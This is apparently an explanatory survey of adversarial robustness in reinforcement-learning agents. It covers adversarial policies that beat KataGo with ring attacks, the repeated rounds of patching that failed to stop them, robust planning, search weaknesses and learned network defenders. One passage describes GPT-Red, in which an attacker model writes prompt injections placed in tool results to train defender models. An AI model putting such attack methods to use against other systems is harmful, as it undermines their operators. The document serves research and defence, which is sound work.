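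| Task | Victims' success without an attack | Victims' success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large war machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at a junction | 72% | 28% |

In the battles, the victims had trained with neutral units that moved at random but had not met any that acted with a purpose. However, the success rates do not show whether the attackers confused the victims or got in their way. Both driving tests used three hostile cars, which could obstruct traffic even if the victim reacted sensibly. Hiding the attackers from the victims, as in the humanoid experiment, would help to separate the two effects.

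Peng and colleagues also retrained one group of victims against fixed attackers. The group's success rate under attack rose from zero to 80 per cent, but without an attack it fell from 95 to 35 per cent. As with the two doors, protection made performance much worse in ordinary conditions, although poor training may explain much of the loss here, since the retraining never settled.

### Frozen victims and unlimited queries

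One objection to these experiments is that they give the attacker too much of an advantage. The second Go adversary trained on about a million games against a victim that never learned from them. A human professional who lost to the ring once would look out for it next time. The operator of a live system might also notice a stranger making millions of queries.

Assuming that the victim no longer learns is often realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems avoid further learning that could introduce new faults. An attacker can also teach others how to exploit a weakness, as Go players did with the ring strategy.

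Unlimited queries are realistic when the attacker can obtain a copy of the victim. Anyone could download KataGo and run it privately, and a buyer of a commercial product may be able to run that privately too. The target's owner would then see no suspicious activity while the attacker trains. Pelrine's wins show that an attacker can develop a strategy on one copy and use it against a system run by someone else, with few or no practice games against it.

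The objection is stronger for a secret system that an attacker meets only occasionally, because training a surrogate requires many examples of the victim's behaviour. Earlier attackers needed tens of millions of time steps to imitate policies for simulated robots, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to require even more. Attacks also don't always transfer well between similar victims. The adversary that exploited early passing won almost every game against the latest KataGo network, but by the end of its training it won only about 22 per cent of games against an older one. Changing the policy often could therefore force an attacker to redo part of the work, although it would not help if the new policy had the same weakness.

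Go is also an unusually convenient target because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. To defeat a physical machine, an attacker needs a simulator of the machine's surroundings as well as a copy of its policy. An attack developed in the simulator then faces its own sim-to-real gap.

Defenders can query their own policy as often as they like before deploying it, which attackers may be unable to do. Defenders may not need to train an adversary to find weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations in which a policy performs badly. Ordinary use is less likely to expose weaknesses than a deliberate search. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their adversaries did.

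## Can training against attackers make an agent robust?

Developers who find a weakness in a policy can train the policy on the attack that exposed it. This usually stops that attack, but the attacker can then train against the updated policy. An agent could in theory prepare for every attack at once by planning for the worst case, but developers in practice train against the attacks they can find, and new attacks have kept succeeding.

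### Planning for the worst case

A *robust MDP* is an MDP in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the designers choose a set $U(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state. The agent then looks for the policy that does best if the least favourable distribution in each set is the true one. Its values satisfy a robust version of the *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

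$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in U(s,a)} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

The maximum is over the agent's actions, and the minimum is over the transition probabilities, which an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks to hurt the agent most. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess at the values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass reduces the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the resulting policy earns at least the computed value on average.

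Suppose a vehicle can advance or hold its position. Advancing gains 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise loses 20, so its average value is $10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20$. Holding is worth 0. If $p = 0.9$, advancing is worth 7, and an ordinary agent advances. If the designers allow for any $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95, advancing is worth −2 in the worst case, and the robust agent holds.

Advancing breaks even at $p = 2/3$, so the robust agent's decision depends only on the lower end of the range. With a range of 0.7 to 0.95, the worst case is a gain of 1 and the agent advances. The probability of each value makes no difference. If designers gave $p = 0.9$ a 99 per cent chance and $p = 0.6$ a 1 per cent chance, advancing would be worth 6.91 on average, but a robust agent with 0.6 in its set would still hold.

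A large set tends to make an agent overcautious, while a small one may leave out the conditions the agent actually faces, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Another source of caution is *rectangularity*, the assumption that nature picks the worst case separately for each state and action. The Bellman equation above relies on it, because an algorithm can't find the worst case one state at a time if nature's choice in one state limits its choices elsewhere. But real dangers are often linked. For example, a drone might have to decide whether to cross each of two valleys, with the same payoffs as the vehicle. A north wind makes $p$ 0.6 in the first valley and 0.9 in the second, and a south wind does the reverse. The wind doesn't change during the flight, so crossing both valleys is worth $7 - 2 = 5$ whichever way it blows. With a rectangular set, nature can choose the bad wind in each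 valley, so each crossing has a worst case of −2 and the drone crosses neither.

### Narrowing the set as evidence arrives

An agent can become less cautious as it observes which possibilities are real. *Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Process for Wide-Area Surveillance with Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (Choi, Li and Li, 2026) proposes a planner that does this for uncrewed aircraft gathering information where an adversary may try to detect or deceive them. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) describes the method and its tests in more detail.

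The planner starts with a short list of threat types, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that switches on and off. Each type predicts what the aircraft's sensors will measure and how likely the adversary is to detect the aircraft. The planner then works as follows:

1. It treats every type as possible at every location and plans for the worst.
2. After each measurement, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type at that location.
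3. It drops any type whose probability falls below a threshold. If one type becomes probable enough, it drops all the others.
4. It plans again with the smaller set.

Choi and Li tested it on a simulated map of 12 locations with three threat types and four ways of using the sensors. They compared it with a robust planner whose set never shrinks and with a planner that always assumes the most probable type is the true one. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

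| Planner | Reward for information | Times detected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Fixed set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Most probable type | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |

The planner that acted on its best guess gathered the most information, but heavy penalties for detection cancelled the benefit. The planner with the fixed set gathered little and was still detected more than twice as often as the adaptive planner. Each threat type required a different use of the sensors, so a planner that never identified the threat could not choose the safest use. By the end, the adaptive planner had identified the threat at every location.

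The test conditions favoured learning. The true type was always on the list and never changed, and the threats affected rewards and detection but not the transition probabilities. The simulated adversary also made no decisions, although the mission that motivates the work involves deception. Because the planner removes types from its set and never restores them, a real adversary could imitate a harmless type until the planner had dropped the dangerous ones, and then change its behaviour. Choi and Li's guarantee would no longer apply, because it holds only while the true type remains in the set.

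### Training as a two-player game

In Go, a robust planner would put every legal reply by the opponent in its set. The robust Bellman equation would then describe perfect play, which is far too much to compute. *Adversarial training* replaces the full set with attackers that a learning algorithm can find. If $\theta$ stands for the agent's parameters and $\phi$ for the attacker's, the aim is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_\phi \; J(\pi_\theta, \nu_\phi)$$

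where $J$ is the agent's expected reward when policy $\pi_\theta$ faces attacker $\nu_\phi$. The attacker may falsify observations or simply make legal moves. As in the defence against learned observation attacks, training usually alternates between improving the attacker and improving the agent, and developers often mix in ordinary practice.

The formula requires the worst attacker, but training finds only one that works. The agent may then learn to stop that attacker without fixing the weakness it exploited. Training the agent and the attacker in turn can also lead them to repeat the same strategies in a cycle, as with the guard and the two doors, unless the agent keeps practising against earlier attackers.

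Alternating training also takes longer than ordinary training. When Andam and colleagues timed two versions on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they took 2.1 and 3.9 times as long. Thorough testing takes a lot of computing too. Running six defences against the full set of learned attackers took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

A defence trained this way can work very well against a fixed attacker and still fail against an adaptive one. The most thorough comparison of fixed and adaptive attackers comes from attempts to repair KataGo, the Go program that lost to a weak player who encircled a ring of its stones.

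### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues chose Go for *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025) because it seemed an easy place to achieve robustness. Go programs are far stronger than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. One side's gain is the other's loss, so playing well and resisting attacks don't conflict in principle. The programs' weakness was also already known and simple enough to explain to a beginner.

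The three standards for a defence were that the program shouldn't make losing blunders that a person would avoid, that an attacker should need a lot of computing power to beat it, and that the program should be able to correct its mistakes by searching for longer. The adversaries had the same access to KataGo as in the original attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training the program on hand-made positions that resembled the ring attack. He started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from these positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent as players found more examples. The original adversary no longer won any games.

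Tseng and colleagues then continued training that adversary against the defended program. Its win rate climbed back from 0 to 92 per cent, and the extra training took 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence. The new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

The researchers also found an attack that did not involve rings. They started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to encircle anything, so that it would explore other strategies. The new adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo playing with 512 visits per move, well above the 64 KataGo needed for superhuman play. The adversary lured KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input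 that marked the forbidden moves.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to the training. By May, the two-stone trick had stopped working altogether, and a ring adversary that had won 65 per cent of games against the December program at 4,096 visits won only 3 per cent. The researchers then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games against the May program even at 65,536 visits.

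The researchers automated nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. About 18 per cent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill.

With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary it trained on. It also beat the earlier adversaries, because its training data still included games against them. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversaries remained weak players. The defence also reduced KataGo's ordinary strength. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66 per cent of games against the final defended one.

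The researchers attacked this final version with two new adversaries. The first, the tenth in the series counting the original, won up to 90 per cent of games, and 42 per cent at 65,536 visits. Training it, including all the earlier rounds, took 26 per cent as much compute as training the victim. The second was trained from the early, pre-ring version, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, and used less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

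Some adversaries in the middle rounds did poorly. The researchers think these adversaries had become stuck refining a mediocre strategy. They doubt that KataGo had briefly become robust, because the last adversary beat every earlier version of it. An attack that fails in training is therefore poor evidence that a policy is safe, since another attempt with a different starting point may succeed.

To test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused its vulnerability, the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

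The original adversary, which had never played this program before, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The attack saved less computation in this case, since the extra training took 409 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer from scratch.

### Why patching works and still isn't enough

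Training KataGo to resist any attack that stayed the same took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training it against the current adversary took 282 GPU-days in total, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. An operator may therefore keep up with attackers if they can see an attack, retrain quickly and survive the first few losses. The operator of an online Go program can probably meet these conditions, but the operator of a system that an attacker needs to defeat only once cannot.

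The defences did not always make new attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new attacks took more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This was true when KataGo searched deeply, but at 256 visits the outsider learned to beat the ninth-round version sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

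Tseng and colleagues say KataGo failed because its training did not produce enough variety and because what it learned from one attack did not carry over well to similar ones. A person who has learned to defend against one ring can usually defend against all of them, because the remedy is nearly always to capture the attacker's small group inside the ring in time. KataGo trained on many examples in which the ring decided the game, but still lost when the size of the ring or the stones inside it changed. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer likewise described the attacks on the transformer and the outsider's attacks as further ring attacks, and put little weight on which variant each adversary found.

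The researchers suspect that the lack of variety comes from self-play, which can settle in a local equilibrium, but they did not test this directly. Ruling out convolution makes self-play a more likely cause, though deep learning in general is still a possible one.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tried a less drastic repair at about the same time. They alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers so that the network could recognize both local shapes and distant connections. This mixed network and a purely convolutional one of the same depth each played the original ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of the games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary games against a set of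 KataGo networks, winning 61 per cent compared with the convolutional network's 54 per cent.

The adversary in this test never trained against the mixed network, so the drop from 70 to 24 per cent is a result against a fixed attacker. KataGo's earlier defences had also achieved such results before new adversaries overcame them. Both networks in the experiment had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings, so a network can apparently acquire this weakness without self-play, although self-play may make it worse.

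If defending against known attacks takes few resources, a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the remaining weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to achieve this. One is to find attacks more efficiently, for instance by disturbing the network's internal signals during training instead of searching for a complete sequence of moves that has the same effect. The other is to improve learning so that one example protects against many variants. They also suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, which would deny them a fixed target but risk data poisoning.

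### Training against a population

A varied set of opponents can expose weaknesses that a single adversary misses. A *population* method keeps many policies and trains new ones against a mixture of them. DeepMind used a population to train the later version of its StarCraft program AlphaStar, and included agents whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main agents.

A general method called *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, works as follows:

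1. Keep a list of policies for each player, which may start with one each.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average results in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game, and calculate the mixture of policies that forms an equilibrium.
4. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture, add it to the list, and repeat.

When neither side can find a response that improves on its mixture, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. In the two-door example, the lists soon contain both doors, so the guard stops switching between them.

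Tseng and colleagues think that PSRO might discover strategies like the ring attack and train the agent to withstand them. Step 4 makes this difficult, because finding even one reliable attack on KataGo took a great deal of training, and PSRO may need many such responses. The guarantee also weakens when responses are approximate, because a search that finds no improvement may have missed one, as happened in the middle rounds of the Go experiment.

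Researchers have started to apply population training to language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play between an attacker model, which writes prompt injections, and models that try to resist them. The system places each attack where the defender will read it, such as in a tool result, and gives the attacker no reward if the attack breaks the rules of the test. As the defenders became more robust, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. An attacker trained against defenders that did not learn did better against those defenders but worse against models it had not trained against.

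Using many defenders also helped. When they were robust to different kinds of attack, the attacker had to probe each one for its particular weakness instead of relying on one trick, as it could when they were all weak in the same way. This helps a developer find as many kinds of failure as possible before an outsider does.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) sets up a similar contest for the software of simulated self-driving cars and humanoid robots. Coding agents write the attack and defence programs. Each defence has to withstand several attackers, one at a time, so the agents writing it can't tailor it to one form of interference. After each round, the attackers see the defence they just faced and revise their programs, so every test after the first is against adaptive attackers.

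*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MAESTRO, a method for training agents in two-player games that selects the opponent and the environment together. An opponent that is harmless on an open racetrack may be dangerous on a narrow one, so choosing them separately could miss the combination that defeats the agent.

### Looking for an equilibrium directly

Some algorithms try to reach an equilibrium without first collecting attackers. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so an attacker that studies the strategy and adapts to it is no more dangerous than a fixed one.

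The best-known method for poker is *counterfactual regret minimization*. It repeatedly plays against itself and keeps a running total of its *regret* for each action at each decision. Regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking that action there. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 3 for betting, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, it next bets 75 per cent of the time, calls 25 per cent and never folds. If an action would have exploited the current opponent, its regret rises and the method chooses it more often, and the opponent's regrets change in response.

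The players' latest strategies may keep changing, but their average strategies approach an equilibrium. If neither player's average regret per game exceeds $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from the average strategies. This bound limits how much any opponent could win, a guarantee that adversarial training does not provide. Tseng and colleagues note that a program based on this method beat professional poker players.

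The method needs to estimate regrets throughout the game, which is hard in very large games. DeepMind's DeepNash used a different method for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see what each other's pieces are. It penalizes a policy for moving away from a reference policy, which damps the cycles that occur in ordinary self-play. Once learning settles, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. Tseng and colleagues report that this scaled to a game with $10^{175}$ times as many possible lines of play as Go, so size alone does not rule out the approach.

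These are the best reasons to expect agents more robust than KataGo, but beating people is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, as KataGo's record shows. The proofs apply only approximately when the agent uses a neural network, and measuring how approximately requires the same kind of attack that broke the Go defences.

The guarantee also depends on the kind of game. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures a minimum result, because the others may change their behaviour together. Peng and colleagues raise this problem with PATROL, a defence based on a game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. PATROL assumes two players with directly opposed interests, so it does not cover the neutral bystanders that made agents fail in their experiments.

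An attacker may also change the rules. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested agents in small versions of poker while an attacker removed some of their actions. One agent used neural fictitious self-play, a method that aims for an equilibrium. Its average reward was −0.06 before the attack, then stayed between about −1.2 and −2.1 during 15,000 more episodes of training under the attack, with no sign of recovery. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a player with fewer options may have no good strategy left. The guarantee provided by the original game's equilibrium no longer holds, because it assumes that every action is still available.

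## Does planning ahead protect an agent?

Adversarial training is meant to remove an agent's mistakes before deployment. A planner can also catch a mistake during play by simulating what would follow. With unlimited search, a Go program could check every line of play to the end and would never lose from a winning position. Real programs search far less and use a neural network to judge the positions they reach.

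### How a search chooses a move

KataGo's search adds one position to its tree per visit. On the way down the tree, at each of KataGo's own turns, it follows the move $m$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(m) + \alpha\,\pi(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(m)}$$

Here $\bar V(m)$ is the average of the network's scores for the positions examined after $m$. The *prior* $\pi(m)$ is the probability the network gave the move before any search. $N$ is the number of visits so far to all moves from this position, $n(m)$ is the number to $m$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A move's second term grows while the search visits other moves, so the search eventually returns to it, sooner if its prior is high. At the opponent's turns, the search follows the move that seems worst for KataGo, again favoring moves with high priors. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most.

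An attacker can gain if the network wrongly scores the positions where the search stops. Averaging those scores cancels errors that differ from position to position. But if, in Go, the network rates a ring of stones that will be captured as safe in almost every position the search reaches, the average is wrong too. More search doesn't help until it reaches positions where the capture is obvious.

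A low prior can also keep the search from trying the right move. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, the network gives one move a high prior, and an untried alternative starts with a score 0.1 lower. If the alternative has a prior of 0.1, the search tries it after about a dozen visits. If the prior is 0.001, it takes about 12,000 visits.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited this weakness in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* by adding two meaningless stones to positions from recorded games. In 58 per cent of the games, they could make KataGo play a losing move even when it ran 50 simulations. In one example, the search barely considered a move that would have captured a large group, because the move's prior probability was too low. Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, since the move history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor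 move. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in the search, but an ordinary opponent could not use this attack.

The search also relies on KataGo's own network to predict the opponent's replies. That works in self-play, where the opponent is KataGo. But an adversary can choose moves to which the network assigns a low probability, and the search spends few visits on them.

### How much does more search help in Go?

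The table shows how often adversaries beat KataGo when it searched less and when it searched more. Wang and colleagues tested the 2022 and May 2023 versions, and Tseng and colleagues tested the others.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Original ring adversary | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
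| May 2023 | Ring adversary, retrained | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | Ring adversary, retrained | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Adversary that builds a larger ring | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last adversary in the series | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary from an early starting point | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

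More search lowered the adversary's win rate in every row, but by very different amounts. The original adversary still won 36 of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a fast home computer. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

These falling win rates may exaggerate how much search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary plans as if KataGo played without search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

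Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo's choice of moves directly, using the last winnable position from each of ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits. KataGo chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

The adversary in those games had trained only against versions of KataGo that used up to 256 visits. A later one, trained against up to 131,072 visits, set traps that took longer to close. In 25 games that KataGo lost while using 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after its last chance to save itself. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 games that it lost to the later adversary while using 10 million visits. If a search has to consider three plausible moves at each turn, looking two moves further ahead takes nine times as many visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits,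 it still chose a losing move when given a billion.

Search can correct a blunder if the punishment comes within a few moves and the network gives the right moves a reasonable prior. It usually fails if the punishment is far off and the network misjudges most of the positions along the way. This probably explains why the new adversary in the last row did so badly against deeper search. Its attack relies on KataGo filling in its own last liberty, so the punishment comes at once, whereas the larger ring takes longer to capture.

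Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search was fixed. Even so, search increases the computation needed to develop an attack, because KataGo has to search during the adversary's training games as well. When the researchers raised KataGo's visits from 256 to 1,024, the new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much computation to beat it.

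### When the planner exploits its own model

A Go program has the rules built in, but a robot's planner often has to rely on a *world model*, a network trained to predict what each action will do. The planner searches for the actions with the best predicted result, and a plan can look good because it is good or because the model's prediction is wrong.

Searching longer can increase how much a planner overestimates the plan it chooses. Suppose every available plan is really worth 0, and the model's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 10 plans then has a predicted value of about 1.5 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 has about 3.2, although both are really worth 0.

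Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in published world models. In the Wall task, a simulated agent has to pass through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples similar ones, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The agent succeeded in 56 per cent of 148 problems when it carried out the plan from round 11, but in 39 per cent with the plan from round 30, although the predicted result had kept improving. When planning was extended to 60 rounds, success fell to 28 per cent.

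In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. The model's predictions were almost useless for telling failed plans from successful ones.

In Wall, the problem was traced to the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of each action and the planner chose actions that were too large.

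| Change to the planner or model | Success in Wall |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| Check that the actions match the predicted movement | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

Tian and colleagues devised the check in the fifth row. A small network takes successive predicted states and estimates the total action needed to get from one to the next. If the planned actions add up to something else, the planner lowers the plan's rating. The check added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time. It did not significantly improve planners that seldom lost solved problems, and in one such case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

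The penalty on disagreement is an *uncertainty penalty*. It treats predictions as unreliable when several trained models disagree on them. In Wall, all five models probably shared some errors because they had learned from the same faulty data, and the penalty cannot detect an error that every model makes.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, used such a penalty to train a policy for a four-legged robot, ANYmal D. The policy practised inside a learned model and received the reward

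$$\tilde r = r - \lambda u$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ measures the disagreement among five predictions of the next observation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but under the true dynamics the robot often collided with things or could not walk. With $\lambda$ at 2 or more, it often just stood still. A value of 1 worked well. The researchers also trained a walking policy on data from the real robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the robot.

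A planner can also limit how far ahead it predicts, since errors accumulate when the model makes predictions from its own earlier predictions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards in a task where a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, and suggests that this was due to a short horizon and a new plan at every step. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to run the planner's action sequences and retrain the model on the results. DAgger does much the same for imitation learning.

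None of these tests included an opponent, who might also push the agent into situations that its model predicts badly.

### Plans that go out of date

Replanning limits the damage from a wrong prediction because the agent carries out only the first part of each plan, then plans again from what it observes. In Wall, when Tian and colleagues stopped each search after 10 rounds, the agent solved 54 per cent of problems with its first plan and 88 per cent after making a second.

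Replanning more often does not always help. *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026) tested planners for search drones. With limited computing time, a planner that replanned after every observation did about as well as one that never replanned, because it had too little time to improve each plan. Replanning halfway through the planning horizon worked best. *ExRL* (2026) describes a different problem for robots that plan several movements at a time. If the situation looks much the same after each small movement, a new plan may begin with the same movement, and the robot never gets to the later steps.

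A plan may expire before the planner finishes it. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) found that this happened in 0.6, 10.8 and 11.1 per cent of cases on three maps where conditions changed over time, even though planning took only milliseconds. An agent that relied on replanning could remain stuck at its starting point. One solution is to prepare in advance a plan that covers every possible starting time.

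In a contested setting, an opponent can act between planning and execution, and can choose its action to defeat the plan. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) models a traveller, Blue, and an opponent, Red, who tries to disrupt the journey and adapts to Blue's route. Faster planning helps Blue respond to a road that Red has already blocked, but it doesn't help if Red can predict the next route and prepare to block it. Blue may then do better by choosing at random among several routes, including some that would be slower without an opponent.

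An agent can do some of its planning before a conflict starts. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) assumes that a network defender will not have time to recompute its whole strategy during an attack. The defender therefore prepares a playbook in advance and adjusts it as its beliefs about the situation change.

### Predicting the opponent

A planner that can predict its opponent's next move can prepare for it. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) reviews an approach similar to Choi and Li's surveillance planner, except that the planner has a list of possible opponents, called *types*, and responds based on its current beliefs instead of the worst case. This approach can also go wrong if the real opponent isn't on the list or changes its behaviour.

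An agent that plans ahead can still make mistakes if its model of the opponent is wrong, as the Go adversary did. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, it lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. In those five, it let KataGo's ring escape, partly because its search treated KataGo as a player that does not look ahead. Wang and colleagues revisited the five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search too. With 10 simulated visits it found the right move in two of them, and with 100,000 it found the right move in all five. An exact simulation for every move would have required far too much computation.

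A planner can also allow for the possibility that its model is wrong. A *restricted Nash response* is the best strategy against an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the planner most. Suppose the guard's model predicts that the intruder will use door A on 80 per cent of nights. If the guard checks door A with probability $g$, where $g$ is at least one half, the chance of a catch is

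$$p\,(0.2 + 0.6g) + (1-p)(1-g)$$

If $p$ is below 0.625, this is highest at $g = 1/2$, the safe strategy. If $p$ is even slightly above 0.625, the guard should always check door A, which catches nobody if the intruder switches to door B.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) therefore adds a check before the agent uses such a strategy. The check calculates the opponent's best response in the original game, without assuming the model is right, and limits how much the agent could lose. This calculation is not feasible for a game as large as Go.

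## How do learned defenders of computer networks fare against new attackers?

Defending a computer network is like playing Go in that the opponent reacts, but the defender sees only part of the network, which also changes as people add machines and software. An intruder can spread between machines in minutes, so companies already automate some responses with fixed rules, such as isolating a machine when a certain alert appears. Reinforcement learning might find better responses, including to attacks for which nobody has written a rule.

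In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning. An agent can't practise against live intrusions on a working network, so almost all the evidence comes from simulators and small test networks.

### The CAGE simulators

In these simulators, the *blue agent* defends the network and the *red agent* attacks it. Some simulators also have green agents, which represent ordinary users. At each step, the blue agent receives alerts and other partial information about the machines, then chooses an action. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a typical reward: −2 when the attacker compromises a machine, −1 when the defender restores one, and +0.1 for not intervening, so the agent has to weigh security against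 disruption. The red agent usually follows a fixed script, so the blue agent can learn to counter it as if it were part of the environment.

Most published comparisons use the CAGE challenges, public competitions supported by a defence research partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In CAGE 2, the network has 13 machines in three sections. The attacker, called the red agent, starts on an office computer and tries to disrupt a critical server in the innermost section. Along the way, it has to find machines, break into them and gain full control of them. The defender, called the blue agent, has monitoring that detects 95 per cent of break-ins. It can examine a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy service, or restore the machine from a clean copy, which interrupts its users. Of the two scripted attackers, B-line takes the most direct route to the server,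 while Meander takes over every machine in one section before moving to the next.

CAGE 4 has a larger network whose size and layout vary between episodes. Five blue agents each watch their own part of it, and their alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks. Actions take time, and a restoration lasts five of an episode's 500 steps. The scripted red agent chooses its actions at random, with fixed probabilities that depend on how far its attack on each machine has progressed. Scores are sums of penalties, so the best possible score is 0. A team that does nothing scores about −6,600.

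Researchers usually compare new CAGE 4 defenders with two earlier ones, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP, which processes the network as a graph, came fifth of 14 in the competition with a score of −194; the winner scored −114. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition and scored −130. It has separate learned policies for different parts of the defence, and an expert-written rule chooses between them. The competition winner scored higher than both, but none of the four teams ahead of KEEP released its code. KEEP and H-MARL Expert became the standard because other researchers could run them.

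### Small changes to a scripted attacker

The winner of CAGE 2, CardiffUni, has one policy trained against the B-line attacker, another trained against the Meander attacker, and a hand-written rule that chooses between them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) tests CardiffUni against versions of the two attackers that had a 50 per cent chance of doing nothing on each turn. When Meander slowed down, the rule chose the policy for B-line. In the worst case, CardiffUni's loss grew by 1,982 per cent, although a slower attacker should be easier to stop.

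King and colleagues' own agent, a graph-based relative of KEEP with a single policy, lost half as much to the slower B-line as to the original B-line, and about as much to the slower Meander as to the original Meander. They tested only one rival, so the experiment does not show that leading defenders in general fail when an attacker pauses. CardiffUni's hand-written rule also partly caused its failure.

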